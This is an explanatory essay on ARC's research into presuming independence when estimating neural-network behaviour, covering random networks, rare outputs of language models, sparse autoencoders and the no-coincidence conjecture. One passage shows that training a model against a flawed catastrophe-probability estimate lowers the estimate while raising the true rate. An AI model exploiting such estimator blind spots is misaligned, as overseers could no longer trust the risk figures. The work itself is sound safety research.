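ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies similar ideas to problems with no layers. One problem is to estimate the fraction of directions that lie in all of k random halfspaces, where a halfspace is all the points on one side of a plane through the origin. Each halfspace contains half of all directions, so presuming independence gives 1/2ᵏ. This is only a first guess. If the vectors that define two halfspaces have a correlation of 0.1, for example, the fraction of directions in both is 0.266 rather than 0.25.

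ARC's method multiplies in one halfspace at a time. After each step, it replaces the product so far with the closest low-degree polynomial, because an exact description would soon become too large. This loses some information. But the remaining halfspaces are random draws from a known distribution, so one can calculate which features of the product are likely to matter in later steps and keep those.

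The same approach works for random 3-CNF formulas, where the problem is to find the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula. Each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations and is true on 7/8 of inputs, so if the clauses were independent, k of them would all be true on (7/8)ᵏ of inputs. For both problems, the methods match or beat sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Results for permanents were mixed. The permanent of an n × n table is a sum of n! products, and the task is to estimate their average. If the entries are random signs, any two of these products are uncorrelated, so the average is almost always very close to zero. Guessing zero has an average squared error of 1/n!, far lower than sampling can achieve with any practical number of samples. If the entries are random 0s and 1s, products that share entries are positively correlated, and ARC's method still does worse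 than sampling.

### A random observer

None of these results depends on assuming that a problem is computationally hard. The theorem holds because random signs cancel, not because the dependence among activations is too difficult to detect.

Small observers can detect the dependence. If two totals have a correlation of 1/16, an observer that checks whether their signs match can distinguish them from independent totals with an advantage of 0.02. A neuron with weights chosen to fit the first layer's activations does much better, because its total in a wide random network can have about three times the variance that independence predicts. So these activations are not computationally independent, except perhaps to observers with very few gates or at a very loose tolerance.

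The activations in an early layer of a random network look nearly independent to a typical random observer, and the later layers are such an observer. This claim is weaker than saying the activations fool every observer of a given size, but it is more informative than assuming that one particular observer fails to detect their dependence, because we know how the observer arose.

The guarantee holds only on average over the weights. If the average squared error is ε², at most 1% of networks can have a squared error above 100ε², but the theorem doesn't identify them.

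Pseudorandomness is relevant in one case, when a secure generator produces the weights from a short seed. If the estimates were noticeably worse for these weights than for truly random ones, a program could distinguish the generator's output from random numbers by computing an estimate and comparing it with the network's average on many sampled inputs. The estimates must therefore work about as well for these weights, down to the accuracy that sampling can check in polynomial time. This reasoning does not extend to trained weights, because a program can easily tell them from random ones by testing how well the network does its task.

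### Matching sampling, and networks that reuse weights

ARC sees these results as cases of its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can be as good as sampling for any network if the estimator is given a suitable explanation. When the weights are random, there is no structure to explain, so the estimator works from the weights alone and has to match sampling's accuracy on average over random draws of the weights.

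The principle only requires mechanistic estimates to match sampling because sometimes there is little structure to exploit. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of an average that depends on 1,024 effectively random computations, when there is time to run only 512 of them. Any method then has a squared error of order 1/512, though a mechanistic one should do slightly better than sampling.

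The conjecture is bold. As Wu and colleagues point out, it implies that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each training step as an inductive step.

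Even in the base case, nobody knows how to match sampling when the number of layers grows along with the width, or when the width stays fixed and the required error shrinks. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, to be much harder.

One reason is that reused weights don't cancel the way independent weights do. If w₁ and w₂ are independent random signs, their product averages to zero, but a sign times itself is always w · w = 1. In an ordinary random network, each layer's weights are independent of the activations they multiply, but a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, so after the first step the activations depend on the weights that multiply them.

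With suitable weights, recurrent networks can also carry out any computation that a computer program can. ARC therefore thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in a random recurrent network than in an ordinary one. An estimator that could handle every program with a time limit, given an explanation of each, would also handle every other kind of network, because one can rewrite any network as a program. So ARC thinks solving the random recurrent case might be major progress towards the full principle.

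## What training does to independence

Gradient descent starts fitting a random network's weights to its activations at the first step. For each weight, it computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss on the training examples, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction depends on how the activations vary together, so the new weights do too.

### A difference between two activations

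Suppose two activations h₁ and h₂ each follow a standard normal distribution, and a later unit computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. If h₁ and h₂ are independent, their difference has variance 2, and the unit's average output is 0.399 × √2 = 0.564. If their correlation is 0.99, the variance is 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02 and the average output is 0.056, so an estimate that assumes independence is ten times too high.

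Gradient descent can create this correlation from nothing. Let p and q be independent standard normal inputs, with h₁ = p and h₂ = up + vq. At the start u = 0 and v = 1, so h₁ and h₂ are independent. Suppose the loss is simply the average output of the later unit. The difference h₁ − h₂ is (1 − u)p − vq, so the average output is 0.399 × √((1 − u)² + v²). That is proportional to the distance between the point (u, v) and the point (1, 0), and gradient descent therefore moves straight towards (1, 0):

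| u | v | Correlation of h₁ and h₂ | True average | Estimate presuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.282 | 0.489 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.538 |

The loss has no correlation term, but making h₂ resemble h₁ lowers the output, so gradient descent makes them positively correlated. If the loss rewarded a large output instead, gradient descent would make the correlation negative, and assuming independence would give too low an estimate.

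Tracking the covariance fixes this example completely, because h₁ and h₂ are jointly normal and so their difference is normal too. But the covariance has to be accurate. When both are standard normal, estimating the correlation as 0.98 instead of 0.99 gives a variance for the difference of 0.04 instead of 0.02, and an average of 0.080 instead of 0.056. A 1% error in the correlation causes an error of over 40% in the estimated average because the two activations nearly cancel.

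A bad estimate can do more damage if we also train a model to lower it. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model to reduce that estimate. Suppose we adjusted u and v in the network in the last row of the table to lower the estimate that presumes independence. That estimate is 0.399 × √(1 + u² + v²), so gradient descent would shrink both u and v to zero. The estimate would fall from 0.538 to 0.399, while the true average would rise from 0.056 to 0.399.

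### Rare outputs of language models

ARC has tested the presumption on small trained language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a transformer would choose a particular next token. (This is a different Wu from the one behind the random-network results.) They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,536 times per token, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

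One of their methods presumes independence between two parts of the activations:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the activations just before the final step, which turns them into a score for each token.
2. Rotate and rescale the activations so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Find the direction in which the smallest move away from the average activation makes the model choose the target token.
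4. Split each recorded activation into its part along that direction, a, and the rest, b.
5. Presume that a and b are independent, and combine every a with every b. This gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and the estimate is the fraction of them that produce the target token.

Sorting the values of a lets the method count the successful combinations without checking every combination. If a and b are independent and contribute equally to the output, the method needs only about 1/√p runs to detect an output with probability p. For a probability of one in 100 million, that is about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

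Wu and Hilton compared this with importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the target token more likely, then weights each draw to correct for the alteration. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur counts for a thousandth each time. One version altered the probabilities of each input token separately, and the other could favour particular combinations of tokens.

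Their score for an estimate depends on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. These are the averages over the eight kinds of input, after the researchers had adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
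| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Presuming a and b independent | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens altered separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, combinations of tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Presuming independence worked better than a constant guess, but both kinds of importance sampling did better still at every model size. Its advantage over the constant guess shrank from 0.80 in the one-layer model to 0.46 in the four-layer model, though three models are too few to show that depth was the cause. Results varied a lot with the input. In the four-layer model, the method scored 1.57 on English words, compared with 2.70 for the constant guess, but on hexadecimal characters it was hardly better than the constant guess.

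The method could have done badly because a and b contributed unequally or because they were dependent. More runs would fix only the first problem. When Wu and Hilton ran the method many more times, it improved and then levelled off, still worse than importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting its performance.

The first version of importance sampling also assumes independence, since it alters each token separately. But its weights correct for the distribution it samples from, so a poor assumption makes the method slow rather than biased. It can still fail in practice by never finding an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton point out that for a model that computes SHA-256, finding such an input would be infeasible, while assuming independence gives a good estimate immediately.

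### Uncorrelated parts that still depend on each other

Whitening removes correlation, but a and b can still be dependent. For example, a and b might each be 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, but never both be 1 on the same input. Their correlation is then −0.001, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 65,536 samples. If the target token appears only when both are 1, its true probability is zero, but combining every a with every b gives an estimate of one in a million.

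Errors in this direction are common in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and inputs, but without first fitting the estimates to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. The independence method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Overestimating the probability of a catastrophe is safer than underestimating it, and the method scored best under a rule that penalized underestimates heavily. But the method can still underestimate, as it would if the three conditions in ARC's earlier example coincided without our knowing.

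Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, it might find a threshold that one activation in ten passes, then a second that one in ten of those passes, and so on for nine stages. Multiplying these probabilities doesn't require presuming independence, because each is conditional on passing the previous stage. When the scoring rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did better than the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. It took 300 to 400 times as long to run.

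The method still presumes some independence, because by default it draws each whitened coordinate of the activations independently. Parulekar and Liu tested how much the choice of distribution mattered, using 12 target tokens on the hexadecimal inputs. When they drew each coordinate from a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With their default distribution, which produces extreme values more often, only one was. That remaining failure disappeared when they let coordinates take extreme values together. The shape of each coordinate's distribution therefore mattered a great deal. Dependence between coordinates may also have mattered, but a single token is weak evidence for that.

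In all these experiments, the input tokens were independent of each other, so the dependence between a and b came from the network, which computes both from the same tokens. Ordinary text would add more dependence, because its words already depend on each other.

More recent work uses activations without assuming that they are independent. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) draws text from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished texts that look more likely to end in the rare event, using the model's activations to help identify them. If the activations are a poor guide, the method wastes effort, as importance sampling does. ARC, by contrast, moved from language models to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this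 research.

### A trained layer on top of a random one

The simplest way to add training to a random network is to train only its last layer. This leaves the joint distribution of the hidden activations unchanged, so any new difficulty comes from the trained weights that combine them.

We can answer some questions without assuming independence. If the input is normal, the preactivations in the first hidden layer are jointly normal whatever the weights are. If the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, we can calculate its mean from the individual activations and its variance from pairs of them. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson, 2026) gives exact formulas of this kind for trained networks with normal inputs.

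But once the network applies another activation function to the weighted sum, the average output depends on the sum's whole distribution, which training can give almost any shape. For example, suppose training the last layer makes the sum equal pqr, the product of three independent standard normal inputs. (A wide enough random hidden layer with a suitable activation function can come close to this.) The sum has mean 0 and variance 1, and all its odd-order cumulants are zero. But its fourth-order cumulant is 24 and its sixth-order cumulant is 3,000, whereas both would be zero for a normal variable.

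If the final step is a ReLU, the true average output is 0.254. Here is what happens if we correct the normal estimate by adding higher-order cumulants one at a time, as we did for the small random layer:

| Cumulants included | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| Up to order 2 | 0.399 |
| Up to order 4 | 0.000 |
| Up to order 6 | 4.99 |

Each correction makes the estimate worse, because the cumulants grow with the order.

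Because of this problem, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was developing an alternative to cumulant propagation in 2025 that treats the weighted sum as a polynomial in the inputs. The polynomial's coefficients serve as the explanation, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them while the network trains. Each cumulant of the sum is then an infinite series of terms built from these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, the algorithm has time to add up enough terms by brute force. For more moderate widths, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to add up the terms and identify those too small to matter.

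### A trained network with 432 weights

When every layer is trained, even a tiny network can be hard to estimate. *AlgZoo*, a collection the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. Some of them take in a list of numbers one at a time and are trained to output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these networks that ARC describes has ten weights and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. It is wrong on about one input in 13,000. ARC derived this error rate from the weights with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. Over part of the input range, the network's decision depends on a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. Training has made the coefficients a₀ and a₁ equal to within about one part in 2,000. The low error rate depends on that near-equality, so an estimate that treated the coefficients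 as unrelated would get the error rate wrong.

ARC could still roughly match sampling on a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, but not on one with 432 weights that reads ten. The larger network has 16 hidden units and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of those units do, and two of them show how strong the dependence can be. After the network has read all ten numbers, unit 7 approximates the largest of zero and the ten numbers, minus the tenth number. Unit 6 approximates the same quantity, but with the ninth number left out of the maximum.

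The two units therefore differ only when the ninth number is the largest, which happens on about one input in ten. If they were independent, they would differ on about 99% of inputs. The difference is useful because the network can't pick out the second-largest number without ruling out the largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it was right 99% of the time.

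Tracking the covariance would show that units 6 and 7 are closely related, but it wouldn't fully describe their difference. Unit 7 minus unit 6 is zero about 90% of the time and never negative, whereas a normal variable with the same mean and variance would be negative roughly 40% of the time.

Training doesn't account for all of the dependence here, because a recurrent network would have some even with random weights. But random weights would be very unlikely to produce two units that agree so exactly except when one particular number is the largest. ARC says that matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough.

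A more flexible description of the activations can help. In the thesis *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) used mixtures of several normal distributions to estimate the accuracy of small recurrent networks on the same task. Unlike a single normal distribution, a mixture can have separate peaks and lopsided tails. Networks that Wu trained to raise this estimate were often more accurate than networks trained in the standard way, although some sampling-based training methods did better still.

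### What is left after removing known features

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for structure in large language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognizable topics or concepts. The sum never matches the original vector exactly, and the difference is the autoencoder's error. If the features captured all the structure that later layers use, we could treat the error as random noise.

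Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as adding a random error of the same size. The later layers evidently respond to something in the autoencoder's error that isn't in random noise.

Later in 2024, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim compared the autoencoder's errors with random changes that better matched the statistics of real activations, and the errors no longer looked unusually harmful. They may have looked harmful before partly because a random error that points equally in all directions mostly points in directions that have little effect on the later layers. This suggests that an estimate should at least keep the covariance of the error, even if it treats everything else about the error as random.

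Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the autoencoder's error, and more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. A large enough observer could always compute the error, because it is a fixed function of the activations, but a linear function is one of the smallest observers. In the terms of the regularity theorem, the autoencoder has stopped while a very simple observer can still predict part of the error.

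Features also depend on each other, often because of the text rather than the network. A passage about French cooking will tend to activate features for France and for food together. In 2025 David Chanin and colleagues showed that an autoencoder tends to mix correlated features together if its dictionary is smaller than the number of real features. We then can't assume that the features it finds are separate pieces whose probabilities we can multiply.

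### Simple statistics come first

More encouragingly, networks seem to learn from simple statistics of their inputs before they learn from complicated ones. Maria Refinetti and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on synthetic images that kept only the mean and covariance of each class of real images. Early in training, these classifiers did about as well on real images as classifiers trained on real images. Their performance diverged only later, when the classifiers trained on real images began to use higher-order statistics that the synthetic images lacked.

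Nora Belrose and colleagues (2024) found the same order of learning using maximum-entropy distributions that match only the low-order statistics of the training data. Networks did well on data from these distributions early in training and then lost the ability. They also found signs that language models learn how often single tokens and pairs occur before they learn longer patterns.

So an estimate that tracks only means and covariances might work well early in training. But these experiments measured which statistics of the input a network uses, not how its activations depend on one another. They also suggest that fully trained networks, whose behaviour we want to predict, rely on higher-order statistics.

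### Independent weights and independent activations

Mathematicians have also proved that the units of some very wide networks stay nearly independent throughout training. In 2018 Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen studied networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its hidden units' outputs. As the width grows, the weights of any few units behave more and more like independent draws from a single distribution, which changes as training proceeds.

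In this theorem, the weights are independent over random starting points for training. But to estimate the average output of one trained network, we need to know whether its activations are independent over random inputs. Suppose training has made every unit compute p + sq, where p and q are independent standard normal inputs and s is +0.1 or −0.1, chosen independently for each unit. The weights of different units are independent, as in the theorem, because the weight on p is constant and the weights on q are chosen independently. But the activations of any two units have a correlation of at least 0.98, because they all respond mainly to p.

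In another limit, often called lazy training, each weight in a wide network moves so little that the hidden activations keep nearly the same joint distribution as in a random network. The many small changes still add up to a large change in the output because gradient descent coordinates them. Training only the last layer causes the same problem, since the hidden activations don't change but the weights applied to them no longer have random signs. The lazy limit also leaves out much of what makes real networks useful, because their hidden layers learn new features.

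### Which dependence matters

The error from presuming independence depends on the weights as well as on the activations. If a unit adds up activations hᵢ with weights wᵢ, ignoring their covariances changes the variance of its total by

Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

With random signs, most of these terms cancel. Gradient descent can match the signs of the weights to the signs of the covariances, so that the terms add up, or set them against each other, as it did with h₁ − h₂. We therefore can't decide which correlations in a layer to ignore by looking only at their size. A correlation of 0.9 is harmless if no later unit combines the two activations, and many tiny correlations can matter a lot, as they did for the bits controlled by a hidden coin.

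Dependence between pairs of activations is probably the most common problem in trained networks, but it is also the easiest to deal with. Even a layer of 1,000 activations has few enough covariances to calculate them all, so it would be unreasonable to assume that pairs are independent.

Joint dependence among many activations is the harder problem. There are far too many groups of activations to track, and the product pqr and the units in ARC's 432-weight network show that training can make the output depend on relationships that covariances don't capture. We could hope to track only the groups that later layers use, but nobody yet has a general method for finding them from the weights or the training history.

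For rare events, even dependence that seldom has a noticeable effect can matter, because an error too small to notice in an ordinary average can be many times the probability of a catastrophe. Good results on average behaviour are therefore weak evidence that the same independence assumptions are safe to use for catastrophes.

It is still unclear how common each kind of dependence is in the largest models. The rare-output experiments used transformers with at most four layers and 512 activations at each position, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their findings hold at modern scale.

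## Does every failure of independence have a reason that can be found?

Training creates dependence that small observers can detect, so we can't defend presuming independence in a trained network by claiming that the dependence is absent or undetectable. A weaker defence is that independence may fail badly only when there is a reason for the failure, and anyone who learns the reason can correct the estimate. The failures in the earlier examples had such reasons. The rule wrongly predicted infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes because one of any two neighbours is even. It gave 3/8 instead of 1/4 for the small circuit because both AND gates take the bit b as input.

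### Coincidences in objects with no seed

This defence would also cover objects that the theory of pseudorandomness leaves out. A pseudorandom generator has a random seed, but the digits of π are a fixed sequence that any program that computes π can recognize. Mathematicians still believe, without proof, that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the sequence in the long run. The first million decimals contain 100,229 threes, and a random sequence would typically contain 100,000, give or take 300.

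The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why people are so confident about unproved statements, such as the statement that about a tenth of the digits of π are threes. His answer, which Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* builds on, is that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the first million digits of π were threes, the count would be 33 standard deviations higher than expected for random digits. Nobody can think of a reason for π to favour the digit 3, so nobody expects it to.

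The no-coincidence principle differs from induction. If we found 110,000 threes in the first million digits, we would expect by induction to find about as many in the second million. The principle would imply only that the surplus has a reason, and that reason might also explain why the surplus stops.

### The Liouville function

The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 gives +1 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gives −1.

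ARC uses this function to show how presuming independence can improve an estimate. Suppose we want the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. We compute λ for 1,000 random numbers, and the values add up to 30. Sampling gives an estimate of 30/1,000, or 0.03. For a mechanistic estimate, we presume that λ averages zero and that its values are unrelated, so the 1,000 values give no information about the rest. The estimate is then 30/2³⁰, or about 0.00000003. If λ behaves like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 above or below zero, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times closer to it than the sampling estimate.

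As presumed, λ averages zero in the long run. This is equivalent to the prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896. The Riemann hypothesis is a much stronger statement. It would mean that sums of λ are hardly larger than sums of coin flips. The sum of N coin flips, each +1 or −1, is typically about √N in size. Let L(N) be the sum of λ(n) for n up to N. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, L(N) is smaller in size than N^(1/2+ε) once N is large enough.

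The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and stayed open until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, so a computer could check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

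A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not establish that the values of λ are independent. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on has sums that never exceed 1, yet each value determines the next. Chowla's conjecture concerns independence between neighbours. For pairs, it states that the average of λ(n)λ(n+1) tends to zero, so all four combinations of signs become equally common. It makes a similar claim for larger groups of numbers at fixed distances from each other.

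ARC, writing before Alpöge released the proof, called the independence of λ's values unproven and said it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. But the hypothesis controls only the sums L(N), and mathematicians don't know how to derive Chowla's conjecture from it. In 2015 Terence Tao proved a weaker version for pairs, in which each n has weight 1/n.

Some values of λ depend on each other. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2n) is always −λ(n). The sum L(N) also differs from a sum of coin flips in a subtler way. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that L(N) is never positive for N of 2 or more, and the conjecture first fails at N = 906,150,257. A sum of coin flips would have only about a one in 38,000 chance of staying at or below zero for that long. L(N) does so because an exact formula for it includes a term of about −0.68√N, which usually keeps the sum negative. Anyone who knows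 about this term can add it to the estimate.

### Reasons that are not proofs

A reason in this sense can fall short of a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 after division by 4 usually slightly outnumber those that leave 1, a pattern called Chebyshev's bias. Up to 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. The natural even split between the two remainders counts the squares of primes as well as the primes, with each square counting as half. The squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so the primes that leave 1 must be slightly fewer to keep the split even.

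In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak turned this argument into a proof that assumed two conjectures. The first was the generalized Riemann hypothesis for functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's proof covers that too, and Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The second conjecture, that the zeros of these functions have no unexpected linear relations, is a separate claim.

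The reason can also be far shorter than the proof. The heuristic argument for the Riemann hypothesis is just that the values of λ should add up like coin flips. Alpöge's original proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and a shorter version that Rubinstein also checked has 76,000.

### Coincidences that need no reason

Some coincidences are just luck. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and we shouldn't look for a reason behind each of them. A coincidence is outrageous only if its probability is so low that we wouldn't expect to find one like it among statements of similar length. By this standard, Pólya's pattern could have been luck, because its probability of one in 38,000 is about 2⁻¹⁵, and it takes more than 15 bits to describe the pattern.

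The same applies to networks. In a random network 1,024 units wide, the correlation between two totals in the first layer is typically about 1/32. Among more than 500,000 pairs, the largest correlation will be around 0.15 by luck. Presuming independence is wrong for that pair, but the only reason is the particular weights that were drawn. Under the principle, then, we can expect to find a reason only for failures of independence too large to be luck.

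### A conjecture about circuits

"Reason" and "outrageous" are too vague for a theorem, so in 2023 researchers at ARC proposed a precise version of the claim for reversible circuits. Every gate in a reversible circuit is one-to-one, so we can always recover the input from the output, and the whole circuit rearranges the strings of a given length.

Take a reversible circuit C that acts on 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture of the Alignment Research Center states that some polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads a reversible circuit and an advice string and then accepts or rejects, satisfies two conditions:

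- If a circuit has property P, V accepts it when given the right advice, and that advice is no longer than some polynomial in the circuit's size.
- V rejects 99% of random reversible circuits, whatever advice comes with them.

The researchers suggest drawing a random circuit with n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three bits and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. The 3n bits are assigned to gates at random in each layer.

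The advice string is analogous to an argument given to a heuristic estimator. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this unlikely property has an unusual feature that a short argument can identify, and most random circuits have no such feature.

### How unlikely the property is

We can estimate the chance of property P by treating a random circuit as a random rearrangement of all strings of 3n bits:

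1. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free.
2. Each of them produces an output that ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. We expect about 2ⁿ such hits in total.
3. Presume that the outputs are independent. The probability of no hits at all is then (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ.
4. Since (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) to the power 2ⁿ is about 1/e, this probability is about e^(−2ⁿ).

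For n = 20, that is less than 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and there are fewer than 2²³²⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the suggested kind, so we wouldn't expect even one to have the property by chance.

Yet some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it for every n, because it turns n zeros at the end into n ones. The estimate is wrong here because this circuit is nothing like a random rearrangement. The advice string can record that each of the last n output bits is the opposite of the corresponding input bit, which V can easily check.

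The researchers reached this version after two others failed. The first concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant function, so this property isn't surprising. V could also ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if it always got 1. The second version concerned circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling is impractical here, because V would need about 2ⁿ tries to expect one all-zeros output. But the random circuits still didn't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to solve this problem too.

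### What is proved about random reversible circuits

The chance estimate relies on the assumption that random reversible circuits behave like random rearrangements. Complexity theorists conjecture that these circuits are pseudorandom permutations, which no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Their proven results concern k-wise independence. A random permutation is approximately k-wise independent, with error ε, if its outputs on any k different inputs are within statistical distance ε of k different strings chosen at random. Gowers began this line of work in 1996 as a way to study ciphers.

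Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, proved this for circuits in which gates connect only neighbouring bits in a fixed pattern. For N bits in a line, about N·k² layers are enough for an error of 2^(−Nk), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a square grid, about √N·k³ layers are enough for an error of 2^(−√N·k). The dependence on N can't be improved for these layouts, because a change to one bit takes about N layers to cross the line and about √N to cross the grid. For gates on randomly chosen bits, *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) shows that about N·k·log(1/ε) gates are enough for an error of ε.

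Pairwise independence is enough to show that property P is rare. A hit is an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. Random circuits have about 2ⁿ hits on average, and if any two outputs are nearly independent, the variance is also at most about 2ⁿ. A circuit with property P has no hits, which puts it about 2^(n/2) standard deviations below the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most about one circuit in 2ⁿ can be that far below. The error in the theorem for bits in a line is too small to affect this bound. For n = 20, at most about one such circuit in a million has property P.

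This bound is much weaker than e^(−2ⁿ), but it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. It also shows that circuits with property P make up almost none of the 1% of circuits that V may accept.

Full pseudorandomness is much harder to prove. An efficient observer can look at any polynomial number of outputs, so a guarantee based on k-wise independence alone would need k to grow faster than any polynomial, which no small circuit could provide. However, Gay and colleagues know of no efficient attack that breaks a permutation built from small gates once it is approximately 4-wise independent. Shlomo Hoory and colleagues conjectured in 2005 that there is none, provided the error is exponentially small. If they are right, random circuits on a grid would be pseudorandom permutations with far fewer layers than bits.

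### Almost NP = coNP

One input that produces a hit is enough to show that a circuit lacks property P. Showing that a circuit has the property seems much harder. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is as hard as any problem in coNP, the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs.

The proof starts with any circuit D that takes n bits and outputs a single bit. It then builds a reversible circuit whose 3n input bits are split into three parts, x, y and z. This circuit leaves its input unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If D(x) = 1 for some x, an input with that x and all zeros in z produces a hit. If D never outputs 1, there are no hits. So the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1.

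If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. V's task is much easier if it has to reject only 99% of random circuits. For example, it could accept any circuit with an unusual mixture of gates, because few random circuits have one.

V sometimes has to accept circuits that lack property P. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Only 2ⁿ settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each produces a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ. About 1/e of these circuits, or 37%, therefore have no hits, which gives them property P by luck, given that their first n bits are idle. The idle bits may be the only reason available, so V has to accept that reason for all of these circuits, including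 the 63% that lack the property.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, and either may be out of reach. If NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would be true, so refuting it would prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. Researchers at ARC suspect that even if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they probably can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The researchers still think someone could find a particular V that seems to work.

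### Stronger, easier and more realistic versions

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) shows how to raise it under an extra assumption. Suppose V wrongly accepts some circuit C. The advice that V accepts, together with an input that gives a hit, proves the error. Whether V wrongly accepts C is therefore an NP question, so an efficient procedure can turn C into a circuit f(C) that lacks property P exactly when V wrongly accepts C.

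De Bona's new verifier takes advice about both C and f(C). If C has property P, so does f(C), and advice exists for both. If V wrongly accepts C, then f(C) also lacks P, and the new verifier can still reject by checking f(C). De Bona assumes that this second check rejects at least a fixed fraction δ of these circuits. After m rounds, the error is at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ. With δ = 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to get the error below one in a million.

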